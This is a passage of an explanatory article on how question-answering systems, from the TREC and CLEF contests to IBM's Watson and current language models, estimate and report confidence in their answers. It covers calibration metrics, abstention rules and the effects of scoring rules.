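# What Earlier Question-Answering Systems Taught About Overconfidence, and What Today's AI Assistants Kept of It

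## What it means for a system to know when it is right

A question-answering system is a computer program that answers questions asked in ordinary language, whereas a search engine returns a list of documents. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea to 1961, when a program named BASEBALL looked up answers to questions such as where the Red Sox played on July 7. Much of the later research dealt with factoid questions, whose answers are short facts such as a name, date or number.

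All question-answering systems make mistakes, and since the early 2000s their builders have worked not only on accuracy but also on getting a system to signal when a particular answer is likely to be wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made this problem part of a public contest in 2002. IBM had to solve a version of it for Watson, the program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and whose name IBM also used for a product for cancer doctors. Today's AI assistants raise the problem again because they can state a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

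A system "knows" when it is right if the number or phrase that comes with its answer is a good guide to whether the answer is correct. This shorthand doesn't require settling whether a program has knowledge in some deeper sense.

### Finding an answer and writing one

Older systems mostly found their answers in documents. One component retrieved passages that looked relevant, and a second, the reader, picked out the answer. *Jeopardy!*-era systems did this with many hand-built components, and later ones used neural networks. *Retrieving and Reading* (2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes two kinds of reader. An extractive reader marks where the answer starts and ends in a retrieved passage, which assumes that the answer is there. A generative reader writes the answer in its own words.

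A large language model can also answer without documents, using only its parameters, the numerical weights set during training. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a closed-book exam. In the open-book version, retrieval-augmented generation, the model receives retrieved passages along with the question.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) compared all three approaches on real queries from Google's search engine. A closed-book model gave the expected answer to 34.5% of them, an extractive system to 41.5% and the paper's retrieval-augmented generator to 44.5%. The cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer are more relevant to confidence. An extractive system must score zero on these, but the generator was still right on 11.8% of them, because it could draw on its parameters or on indirect clues. The same freedom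 lets it respond when it has no basis for an answer, and it failed to give the expected answer in the other 88% of these cases.

An extractive system can also be wrong, but unlike a bare generated answer, it points to a passage that a reader can check. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

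### Confidence, calibration and ranking

Confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. It may be an internal number that users don't see, or it may be stated in the reply, as a figure or in words.

A system's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often its answers are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Formally, P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every *p* from 0 to 1. Similarly, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which weather forecasters give a 30% chance of rain. The most common failure is overconfidence, in which the system's stated or implied confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right.

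Ranking answers by confidence is a separate ability from calibration. A system ranks well if its right answers get higher confidence than its wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) explains that choosing which questions to answer depends only on relative confidence, while calibration depends on absolute confidence. Loose usage often conflates the two. Jurafsky and Martin, for instance, describe a calibrated system as one whose confidence correlates highly with the probability of being correct, which is closer to ranking.

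Abstention means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". A system has reason to abstain when nobody could answer from the material it was given, as with the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, a reading test from 2018. It also has reason to when the material contains the answer but the system would get it wrong. Only the second case requires an estimate of the system's own reliability.

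Suppose that two systems, A and B, return the same ten answers, four of them right, and differ only in their confidence.

| Answer | Result | A's confidence | B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 2 | right | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 3 | right | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 4 | right | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.82 | 0.40 |
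| 9 | wrong | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.72 | 0.40 |

System A ranks its answers perfectly, giving every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one. As probabilities, though, its confidence scores are far too high, averaging 87% when its accuracy is 40%. System B is calibrated on these ten answers, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones.

The standard measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win. A scores 1, and B scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, because every pair is a tie.

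For calibration the usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo and colleagues compute it by sorting the answers into bins of equal width by confidence. Within each bin they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

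With bins a tenth wide, A's answers fall into three of them. The top bin holds four answers with an average confidence of 0.95, all right. The next holds four that average 0.85, all wrong, and the last holds two that average 0.75, also wrong. So

ECE = 0.4 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.85| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.75| = 0.02 + 0.34 + 0.15 = 0.51.

An ECE of 0 is perfect, and 0.51 is very poor. B's ten answers all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.40, so its ECE is 0. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both cite this degenerate case as a reason to report AUROC alongside ECE. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all of A's answers went into a single bin, the slight underconfidence at the top would cancel some of the overconfidence below, and the ECE would drop to 0.47.

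Real systems show milder forms of both patterns. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that open language models from several families separated their right answers from their wrong ones well but still had high ECE, which is A's problem. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three ways of reading a model's confidence had nearly equal ECE, between 0.036 and 0.043, but one had more than double the resolution of another, meaning it was far better at separating likely successes from likely failures. This comparison is rough because the pooled figures for the three signals came from different sets of questions.

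A's fault is easier to repair. An engineer with a record of past results can rescale A's numbers without changing their order. Rescaling can't give B a ranking, because its identical numbers would stay identical.

### When to answer

Whether a system should answer at all depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose *c* points and an abstention earn 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, then answering earns on average

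*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

This beats the 0 points for abstaining when *p* > (1 − *p*)*c*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, and so the rule is to answer only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the general principle to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should reject a case. Kalai and colleagues start from the other end in their 2025 preprint: they pick a threshold *t* and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the same rule turned round. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, a slip; the formula gives 3.)

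Here is what happens when A and B apply the rule to their own confidence on the ten answers above.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer if confidence exceeds | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0 | 0 | answers 10, scores 4 | answers 10, scores 4 |
| *c* = 1 | 0.5 | answers 10, scores −2 | answers none, scores 0 |
| *c* = 9 | 0.9 | answers 4, scores 4 | answers none, scores 0 |

At *c* = 0, which is how binary grading works, a guess can only help, so confidence is irrelevant. At *c* = 1, the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. A's inflated confidence leads it to answer all ten questions, and it scores lower than if it had answered none. At *c* = 9, a single mistake cancels nine right answers. A does very well here, but only because its confidence happens to be above 0.9 on its right answers and below 0.9 on its wrong ones. Someone who had seen A's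 past results could set the cut-off at 0.9 regardless of the penalty and get 4 points every time. B never loses points, but it stops gaining them once the penalty for a mistake is close to the reward for a right answer.

The rule also works in reverse, giving the penalty that a system's behaviour implies. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, abstained when its confidence fell below about 39% if no one had given it a threshold. If that confidence were calibrated, the cut-off would suit someone for whom a wrong answer is only about 0.63 times as bad as a right one is good, a weighting few doctors or lawyers would accept.

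In practice *c* is hard to determine. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that it varies with the question and the person asking: inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. Abstaining may also do harm if a patient then waits longer for a doctor.

Frequent abstention also doesn't prove that a system is following the rule. Moon stated the threshold in the prompt to 12 versions of small open language models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but it changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the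 wording of the instruction and hardly at all to the threshold.

### Precision against percent answered

A single confidence threshold gives one result, while sweeping the threshold from high to low shows the full range a system can achieve. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), IBM's overview of the project, plots two quantities as the threshold moves. Percent answered is the share of questions the system answers, and precision is the share of those answers that are right. At 100% answered, precision is the system's accuracy over all questions.

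Two imaginary systems, both 40% accurate, illustrate the curve of precision against the percentage of questions answered. The first ranks its answers perfectly by confidence. Out of 100 questions, it starts with the 40 it gets right, so its precision stays at 100% until those run out. After 50 questions it has 40 right and 10 wrong, which is 80% precision, and by the time it has answered all 100, precision has fallen to 40%. The second system's confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, so its curve is a flat line at 40%.

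Systems A and B above are small-scale versions of these two. Four of A's five most confident answers are right, while five of B's answers picked at random would include two right ones on average. A is therefore far more useful than B to a user who can take the unanswered questions elsewhere, even though their accuracy scores are the same.

However, the curve depends only on the order of the answers, so halving all of A's confidence figures would not change it. The same is true of the confidence-weighted score that NIST's contest used in 2002. A system can therefore have an excellent curve and still be grossly overconfident. That overconfidence does harm when a person takes "88%" at face value, or when a program compares it with a threshold, as Watson did to decide whether to press the buzzer.

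### From 1999 to 2026

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | NIST adds a question-answering track to TREC, its yearly series of contests in text retrieval. |
| 2002 | TREC requires systems to order their answers by confidence, and to respond "NIL" when they find no answer in the documents. |
| about 2007 | IBM Research begins work on Watson. |
| 2011 | Watson wins *Jeopardy!* IBM later trains a commercial product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. |
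| 2017 | Guo and colleagues find that newer neural networks are more accurate than older ones and worse calibrated. |
| 2018 | SQuAD 2.0 mixes in questions that its passages do not answer. |
| 2020 | Lewis and colleagues combine retrieval with a text generator. |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 2023 | OpenAI publishes plots of GPT-4's calibration, which is good before reinforcement learning and worse after it. |
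| 2025 | Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing, and propose stating the penalty in the question. |
| 2026 | Kalai and colleagues report in *Nature* that four leading models, GPT-5 among them, score worse than constant abstention when a mistake costs 3 or 9 points. |

The evidence from these years is of several kinds, which support different conclusions. A contest gives every system the same questions and shows which did better. As Voorhees notes of TREC in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003), such a comparison needs only relative scores, so a win is weak evidence of how often the winner will be wrong on somebody else's questions. A televised match is weaker still. Ferrucci and colleagues concede that a few games, which a lucky bet can decide, are not a statistically meaningful measure of question answering. Laboratory tests on hundreds or thousands of questions yield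 error rates, but only for questions like those in the test. When Moon tuned a confidence threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the threshold did worse at the 0.75 level than telling the models that they could abstain. Case reports, such as a leaked memo or an audit at one hospital, can establish that a failure happened and sometimes how, but they give no rate without a count of the cases that went well. Experiments are the best evidence about causes because they change one thing and hold the rest fixed, as Moon did with the added line, but they usually take place in artificial conditions, where no patient's treatment depends on the answer.

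## Public contests that scored confidence

When NIST added question answering to TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference) in 1999, the rules gave systems no advantage for withholding doubtful answers. By 2002, the rules scored how well a system distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, but the contest dropped that requirement a year later.

### From five guesses to one answer

At first a system could return up to five answers to each question, in order of preference. Each answer was a snippet of text with the number of the news article it came from, and a human assessor decided whether the snippet contained the answer. Each question earned the reciprocal of the rank of the first right answer: 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and so on down to 1/5, or nothing if none was right. The system's score was the mean over all questions. A fifth guess could raise this score but never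 lower it, so a system had no reason to leave a slot empty. NIST knew about this weakness and listed "no credit for system knowing it doesn't know" among the measure's properties on a slide titled *Reciprocal Rank*.

In 2001 NIST stopped guaranteeing that the documents contained an answer to every question. If there was no answer, the correct response was "NIL", so systems needed a rule for when to give it. The University of Montreal's QUANTUM system, described in NIST's *Proceedings* (2001), looked for a sharp drop in score from one candidate answer to the next.

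A NIL response is a claim that the documents contain no answer, and it can be right or wrong. The rules had no response for a system that was merely unsure, and many systems used NIL for this anyway. Voorhees, who ran the track for NIST, noticed that in 2002 systems tended to put their NIL responses at the bottom of their confidence order. That makes sense if NIL meant that the system had found nothing, but much less sense if it meant that the system had checked and concluded there was no answer.

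The 2002 contest had 500 questions, which NIST took from the logs of the search engines MSNSearch and AskJeeves. Systems had to find the answers in about 1,033,000 news articles. NIST now required exact answers instead of snippets, which had become hard to defend. In 2001, assessors had to accept fragments such as "Known; Mississippi; US,; Minnesota;Gulf Mexico" when the question was which US river is known as the Big Muddy. NIST also allowed only one response per question and required each system to rank its 500 responses from most to least confident. Voorhees's reason for the ranking was that in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than a "Don't know".

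### The confidence-weighted score

Voorhees (2003), in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, describes the new measure as a test of whether a system can recognise that it has found a correct answer. For *Q* questions,

confidence-weighted score = (1/*Q*) × Σ (number right among the first *i* responses ÷ *i*), summed over *i* = 1 to *Q*.

To compute it, go down the list, note at every place the share of responses that have been right so far, and average those shares. With four questions, two of them answered correctly, the best and worst orders give:

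| Place | Right answers first | Share right so far | Right answers last | Share right so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1/1 | wrong | 0/1 |
| 2 | right | 2/2 | wrong | 0/2 |
| 3 | wrong | 2/3 | right | 1/3 |
| 4 | wrong | 2/4 | right | 2/4 |
| Score | | 0.79 | | 0.21 |

Accuracy is 50% in both cases. If the answers were in random order, the expected share of correct answers up to each place in the list would also be 50%, and so would the expected score. In *TREC2002 QA at BBN*, the report of one of the competing teams, Xu, Licuanan and colleagues therefore judge a confidence estimate by how much the system's score exceeds its accuracy, since that difference comes from the ordering.

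Accuracy also limits the score a system can reach by ordering its responses well. If a system with accuracy *a* orders its responses perfectly, the share right stays at 1 for the first *aQ* places and then falls as *aQ*/*i*. For a long list, the average is about *a*(1 − ln *a*), so a system with an accuracy of 0.284 could score no higher than about 0.641.

The measure weights the top of the list most heavily, because a right answer in first place counts towards all 500 shares and one in last place counts towards only one. By the formula, a right answer in first place is worth about 3,400 times as much as one in last place, and about ten times as much as one in 250th place. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, object that the questions at the bottom hardly count.

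### The 2002 results

Scoring confidence changed the rankings. The run exactanswer (a run is one complete set of responses) beat the run pris2002 despite having 19 fewer right answers, 54.2% against 58.0%. Lower down, a run with 124 right answers scored 0.434 and one with 152 scored 0.433. The first made up for having 28 fewer right answers by ordering its responses better. It achieved about 54% of the improvement over random order that its number of right answers allowed, and the second achieved about 36%.

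Most teams ordered their answers using simple signals. Voorhees reports that nearly all used the type of question, since some types are easier than others, and that some used the score their system had used to choose among candidate answers. Only a few trained a predictor on questions from earlier years.

Systems were much worse at recognising unanswerable questions. For 46 of the 500 questions, neither the assessors nor any system had found an answer in the documents, so the correct response was NIL. NIST reported how often a system's NILs were right (precision) and what share of the 46 it caught (recall). Among the leading runs, all but the winner, from Language Computer Corporation, scored low on these measures. Ranking answers by confidence and detecting a missing answer were different skills, and a system could do well in the contest without being good at detecting missing answers.

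Disagreements among assessors give some reason to doubt these standings. Voorhees had three assessors judge every response independently, and they disagreed about 1,886 of 15,948 responses, or 11.8%. Excluding the responses that all three called wrong leaves 3,725, and they disagreed about half of those. Often the dispute was over exactness. When the question was whom Tom Cruise was married to, some assessors accepted "Kidman" and others insisted on "Nicole Kidman".

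Voorhees then checked whether the disputes affected the ranking of the systems. She re-ranked all the runs using each assessor's judgments alone and compared the results with the official ranking by Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The mean τ was 0.930 under the confidence-weighted score and 0.945 under a simple count of right answers. NIST considers anything above 0.9 acceptable. The new measure was a little less stable because it gave more weight to the answers a system was most confident about. Under the formula, if an assessor reversed the verdict on a system's five most confident answers, the system's score would change by about 0.055 and its accuracy by 0.01.

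The choice of questions also affects the results. To measure this, Voorhees repeatedly drew two separate sets of questions from the 500, counted how often they ranked a pair of runs differently, and extrapolated to full-sized tests. When two runs differ by 0.05, about 8% of such comparisons would rank them in the wrong order. To get below 5%, the difference has to be at least 0.07. By this standard, the runs in third to fifth place were tied, as were those in sixth to tenth. The exactanswer run in second place was outside both groups, so its lead over pris2002 was probably more than luck.

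### How BBN estimated its confidence

BBN Technologies, a research company in Massachusetts, used a method simple enough to redo by hand. Xu and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability that an answer is correct given the question and the answer, but they had far too little data to do so directly. For their base run, they instead used three features and calculated how often answers with each feature had been right on factoid questions from the two previous contests.

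One feature was whether the candidate answer had the right grammatical role. For "Who killed X?", the candidate should be the subject of "killed" in the article and X its object. Past answers that passed this test had been right 49% of the time, and those that failed it 23%. Another feature was how many of the question's content words appeared in a 30-word window around the answer. For questions with four content words, past answers had been right 10% of the time when the window contained none or one of them, 12% when it contained two, 19% when it contained three and 34% when it contained all four. The last feature was the type of answer required. The system had done best on people (39% right) and less well on locations (24%), and it had got every question that called for an animal wrong.

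The confidence of a new answer was the plain average of the three percentages. Take a question about a person, with an answer that passes the grammatical test and has all four content words nearby:

(0.49 + 0.34 + 0.39) ÷ 3 = 0.41.

A location that fails the test and has only one of four words nearby scores (0.23 + 0.10 + 0.24) ÷ 3 = 0.19, so the system would rank it well below the other answer.

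Averaging is a crude way to combine evidence. An answer supported by three separate clues should be more likely to be right than any one of them would make it, but an average can never exceed the highest number in it. Averaging therefore brings the confidence scores closer together, but it need not change their order much, and BBN had to submit only the order.

BBN's two other runs also searched the web. The system sent each question to Google, collected the names, dates and numbers of the right type in the summaries of the top 100 hits, and took the most frequent one as its answer. Run B averaged two probabilities, one based on the question type and the other on the answer's frequency. Run C combined the frequency with a check of whether the base run had found the same answer in the news articles. Xu and colleagues added the check because so much web content was of dubious quality.

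| Run | Basis of confidence | Accuracy | Confidence-weighted score | Ceiling | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (base) | grammar, nearby words, answer type | 0.186 | 0.257 | 0.498 | 23% |
| B | answer type, web frequency | 0.288 | 0.468 | 0.646 | 50% |
| C | web frequency, agreement with run A | 0.284 | 0.499 | 0.641 | 60% |

The last column gives the gap between accuracy and score as a percentage of the gap between accuracy and ceiling. Run C was BBN's best by the contest's measure, though it had slightly fewer right answers than run B. C scored only 0.031 higher than B, well short of Voorhees's 0.07, so the difference may be due to chance. Both runs clearly scored higher than A. Repetition across many web pages and agreement between two search methods were far better signs of a right answer than the wording of a single passage.

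These are good results for ranking, but they don't test calibration. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the score "does not directly reflect the goodness of the confidence estimation". From their own figures, the base run's probabilities appear to have been too high. On the earlier questions, even the answers that failed the grammatical test were right 23% of the time, so overall accuracy must have been at least 23%. On the 2002 questions it was 18.6%, perhaps because assessors now required exact answers. Probabilities carried over from the easier years would have overstated the system's chances, and the contest's scoring could not detect this. The overconfident System A, from the table of ten answers above, would score 0.74 under NIST's formula, the highest possible score for a system with four right answers out of ten.

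### Predicting failure at Microsoft

Researchers at Microsoft worked on the same problem outside the contest's scoring. Their system, AskMSR, relied on answers appearing many times on the web. It rewrote "When was the paper clip invented?" as the beginning of a likely answer, "The paper clip was invented", and sent this to a search engine along with looser queries. It then counted the short word sequences in the results, giving more weight to those from more precise queries. Fifteen hand-written filters favoured candidates of the right kind, such as numbers for "how many" questions, and a last step joined overlapping fragments. AskMSR had a right answer among its top five for 61% of 500 TREC questions from 2000.

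In *An Analysis of the AskMSR Question-Answering System*, Brill, Dumais and Banko wanted AskMSR to decline questions it would get wrong. They complained that TREC gave a wrong answer the same score as no answer, which was unsuitable for a system with real users. Ideally, the system would spot a hopeless question before spending any time on it, so they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, on features of the question alone: its words, its length and its number of capitalized words. The tree showed that AskMSR did worst on questions containing "how" and best on short "who" questions. It looked useful on the questions from 2000, which were its training data, but not on those from 2001, because it had fitted chance patterns in the training set.

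A much cruder signal, the score AskMSR had already given its top answer, was useful on both sets, although it was not presented as a probability. Its correlation with whether the top five included a right answer was 0.363, compared with 0.270 for the margin between the first and second answers. A second decision tree that could use all the signals, including this score and the number of passages found, did no better than the score alone. The number of passages was still informative. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.238 when the precise queries found nothing and 0.628 when they found between 100 and 400 passages.

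A correlation of 0.363 is modest, partly because the answer key was outdated and incomplete. In 34% of the cases that counted as complete failures, either the right answer had changed since TREC's articles appeared or the system's answer was correct but missing from the key. Leaving out questions whose answers change with time raised the correlation to 0.401. Even so, for both AskMSR and BBN's system, evidence from the search for an answer predicted success better than features of the question itself did.

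In *Web-Based Question Answering*, the Microsoft group (Azari, Horvitz and colleagues, 2003) went on to build probabilistic models of the quality of AskMSR's answers and used them to decide how many queries to send to the search engine. They weighed the benefit of sending more queries against the computer's effort, which is easier to measure than the harm a wrong answer does to the person who asked.

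### Back to plain accuracy

TREC's confidence ranking lasted one year. The main task of 2003 mixed factoid questions with requests for lists and definitions, scored each kind separately and combined the results. For factoids, accuracy replaced the confidence-weighted score. The abstract of the official overview in NIST's *Proceedings* (2003) gives no reason for the change, nor do Peñas and Rodrigo in recounting it. Two plausible reasons, neither documented as NIST's, are that a single confidence ranking fits awkwardly with three kinds of question, and that the score was harder to interpret and somewhat less stable than a count of right answers.

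TREC kept NIL as a valid answer. It was the correct response to 30 questions in 2003, according to NIST's *2003 QA Main Task*, and to 22 of the 230 factoid questions in 2004. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* gives each leading system's precision and recall on NIL, from which one can calculate how many times each system answered NIL.

| Group | Factoid accuracy | NIL responses | Of these, correct (out of 22) |
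|---|---|---|---|
| Language Computer Corporation | 77.0% | 14 | 12 |
| University of Wales, Bangor | 64.3% | 77 | 19 |
| National University of Singapore | 62.6% | 18 | 6 |
| Saarland University | 34.3% | 62 | 11 |
| IBM Research | 31.3% | 0 | 0 |

Only the winner used NIL, meaning "no answer", both sparingly and correctly. Bangor caught nearly all of the 22 unanswerable questions by answering NIL to a third of the test, including 58 questions that had answers. IBM, whose TREC system later served as a baseline for Watson, never used it. The next five groups each found between one and three of the unanswerable questions. For three of those groups, MIT, Korea University and the University of Sheffield, fewer than 9% of NIL answers were correct, compared with the 9.6% expected from picking questions at random.

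The scoring gave them little reason to improve. Binary grading took no points off for a mistaken NIL, so the best policy was to guess, answering NIL whenever that seemed likelier to be correct than the top candidate, even if both were unlikely. Factoids made up half of the final score, and the 22 questions in this category made up less than 5% of it.

These figures also don't show how often real users ask for something the articles don't contain. NIST staff edited the 2004 questions heavily and discarded many because the articles didn't answer them, so the organisers chose the proportion of unanswerable questions. NIST's *TREC 2005 Question Answering Track Guidelines* kept the same evaluation method for another year. Unanswerable questions became prominent again much later, in datasets such as SQuAD 2.0.

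### How CLEF rewarded silence

The Cross-Language Evaluation Forum, or CLEF, ran similar contests in Europe for questions and documents in several languages. Its question-answering track scored accuracy from the start, but its researchers kept looking for a way to reward systems for withholding answers that were likely to be wrong. Peñas and Rodrigo, who took part in this work, also had an engineering motive. A typical system retrieved passages, extracted candidate answers and ranked them, and errors accumulated across these stages. If each of the three stages succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed together only 51% of the time. A component that could detect a bad answer could make the system search again.

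A pilot task in 2004 used the confidence numbers themselves. Each system attached a score from 0 to 1 to every answer, and the measure, called K1, was

K1 = (sum of scores on right answers − sum of scores on wrong answers) ÷ number of questions.

A score of 0 amounted to an abstention. Peñas and Rodrigo found K1 hard to interpret because a positive value need not mean more right answers than wrong ones. For instance, one right answer at 0.9 outweighs two wrong ones at 0.4. A more important flaw for calibration is that K1, the only measure in these contests that used the stated confidence values directly, rewarded systems for exaggerating them. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the system gives it the score *s*, the expected contribution is *s*(2*p* − 1). This is largest at *s* = 1 when *p* is above one half, and at *s* = 0 when *p* is below one half. A system that was 60%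 sure therefore did best to report complete certainty.

From 2006 CLEF ran a separate Answer Validation Exercise, in which systems received a question, a candidate answer and a supporting text and had to accept or reject the answer. In 2007 the organisers gave credit for correct rejections, on the assumption that the system could have used the chance to find another answer, with its usual rate of success. Peñas and Rodrigo turned that idea into a measure for whole question-answering systems, c@1:

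c@1 = (1/*n*) × (right answers + unanswered questions × right answers/*n*),

where *n* is the number of questions. Each unanswered question earns a fraction of a point equal to the system's overall accuracy. A system that answers everything gets its ordinary accuracy, and one that answers nothing gets zero.

They chose this measure by ruling out the alternatives. The obvious scheme of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer ranks systems exactly as if every unanswered question were half right. They saw no reason for the value to be half, or to be the same for good and bad systems. If each unanswered question instead earned credit equal to the system's precision on the questions it did answer, a system could get full marks by answering the one question it was sure of and skipping the rest. Using the system's error rate would be worse still, since a system that answered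 one question wrongly and skipped the rest would earn an almost perfect score.

Peñas and Rodrigo tried c@1 on 44 runs from CLEF's 2009 contest, which had 500 questions. Four of the runs show what it changed:

| Run | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy | c@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icia091ro | 237 | 156 | 107 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| uaic092ro | 236 | 264 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| loga092de | 187 | 230 | 83 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
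| base092de | 189 | 311 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The first two have the same accuracy, although one gave 108 more wrong answers than the other. In the second pair, c@1 reverses the ranking by accuracy. It was also about as dependable as accuracy. On sets of 250 questions, two systems had to differ by at least 0.09 on either measure for 95% confidence that the higher-scoring one really was better. Slightly more pairs of runs differed by that much under c@1 (58.4%) than under accuracy (55.0%).

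What c@1 asks of a system becomes clearer if one works out when silence pays. Comparing the expected score from answering one more question with the score from leaving it blank, the system gains by answering when its probability of being right exceeds roughly

accuracy ÷ (1 + share of questions unanswered).

For icia091ro this is 0.474 ÷ 1.214, or 39%. A system that is right 90% of the time and rarely abstains should leave a question blank at 80% confidence, while one that is right 20% of the time should answer at 25%. So the worse the system, the lower the confidence at which guessing improves its c@1 score. That is defensible in a contest, which aims to reward each team for using what its system can do. It is backwards for a user, because the harm from a mistake has nothing to do with the system's average quality. TREC and CLEF could set any penalty for an error in their formulas because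 nobody was going to act on the answers.

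## IBM's tests of Watson for Jeopardy!

In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants compete over clues worth fixed sums of money, and the first to press the buzzer gets to answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the other two players a chance to answer. In the earlier formula for when to answer, this means *c* = 1, so a player who thinks only of their own score should answer whenever they are more likely to be right than wrong.

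IBM's contestant, Watson, therefore needed a confidence estimate for every clue before the buzzers opened, on average about three seconds after the clue appeared. Ferrucci and colleagues aimed for Watson to answer roughly 70% of clues with more than 80% precision. They had studied nearly 2,000 past games, in which winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, averaged 62% of the clues at 92% precision. These figures understate how many clues the champions could have answered, because they exclude clues where an opponent buzzed first.

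IBM's existing system, PIQUANT, fell far short of this. A team of four had developed it over six years for contests such as TREC, and after a month of adaptation it got 13% of 500 *Jeopardy!* clues right. On the 5% of clues it was surest of, its precision was 47%. That was more than three times its overall accuracy, so its confidence was informative, but it would still have lost money on those clues. The document collection contained the answers to over 90% of the clues, so missing documents were not the main problem. OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, also got less than 15% of the clues right, although it had answered 45% of the TREC 2002 questions correctly with the help of a live web search.

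Of two cruder baselines, a plain text search found more right answers overall than a database lookup, but its scores were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The lookup seldom found a match but was more reliable when it did. IBM wanted both the search's coverage and the lookup's reliability, and it ended up combining more than 100 techniques in one system.

### How DeepQA weighed the evidence

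DeepQA, the software architecture that IBM adopted in late 2007, began by parsing the clue and looking for a word that gave the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. A sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 different types, far too many for a short hand-made list like the one BBN had used at TREC.

Next, DeepQA searched its stored texts and databases, without access to the web, and collected several hundred candidate answers to reduce the chance of missing the right one. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. For the other 15%, later analysis could not produce it, so the best possible outcome was a low confidence score.

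A quick filter cut the list to about 100 candidates. DeepQA then searched again for each candidate, adding it to the query, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the results. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", for which one retrieved passage was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One scorer counts the words that the clue and the passage share, giving more weight to rare words. Another measures the longest similar stretches of text, such as the date. Both give "Ford" and "Nixon" nearly the same score because the two names occur in the same sentence. A third compares the logical structure of the clue and the passage. The clue is about the person who was pardoned, and in the passage that is Nixon, so "Nixon" scores well and "Ford" does not.

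Other scorers checked facts about the candidates. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and comparing dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Sometimes the evidence conflicted. When the clue asked which country shares Chile's longest border, Bolivia had the higher simple search scores because a border dispute had often been in the news. Argentina still ranked first overall because it scored higher on geography, support from individual passages and source reliability.

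DeepQA also had to recognise when two candidates were the same answer. One source might describe "John F. Kennedy" as a president and another might place "Jack Kennedy" in Massachusetts, which would split the evidence for one answer between two names. The system merged such variants before calculating confidence. Merging could also lose a right answer, as Gondek, Lally and colleagues explain in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, if the system combined "J.F.K." with "John F. Kennedy International Airport" and kept the wrong name. DeepQA therefore ranked the candidates before merging them and normally kept the higher-ranked name. It still missed some matches. In the televised games, Watson treated "Steve Wynn" and "Stephen A. Wynn" as different responses, as the magazine The New Atlantis noticed.

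### From scores to a probability

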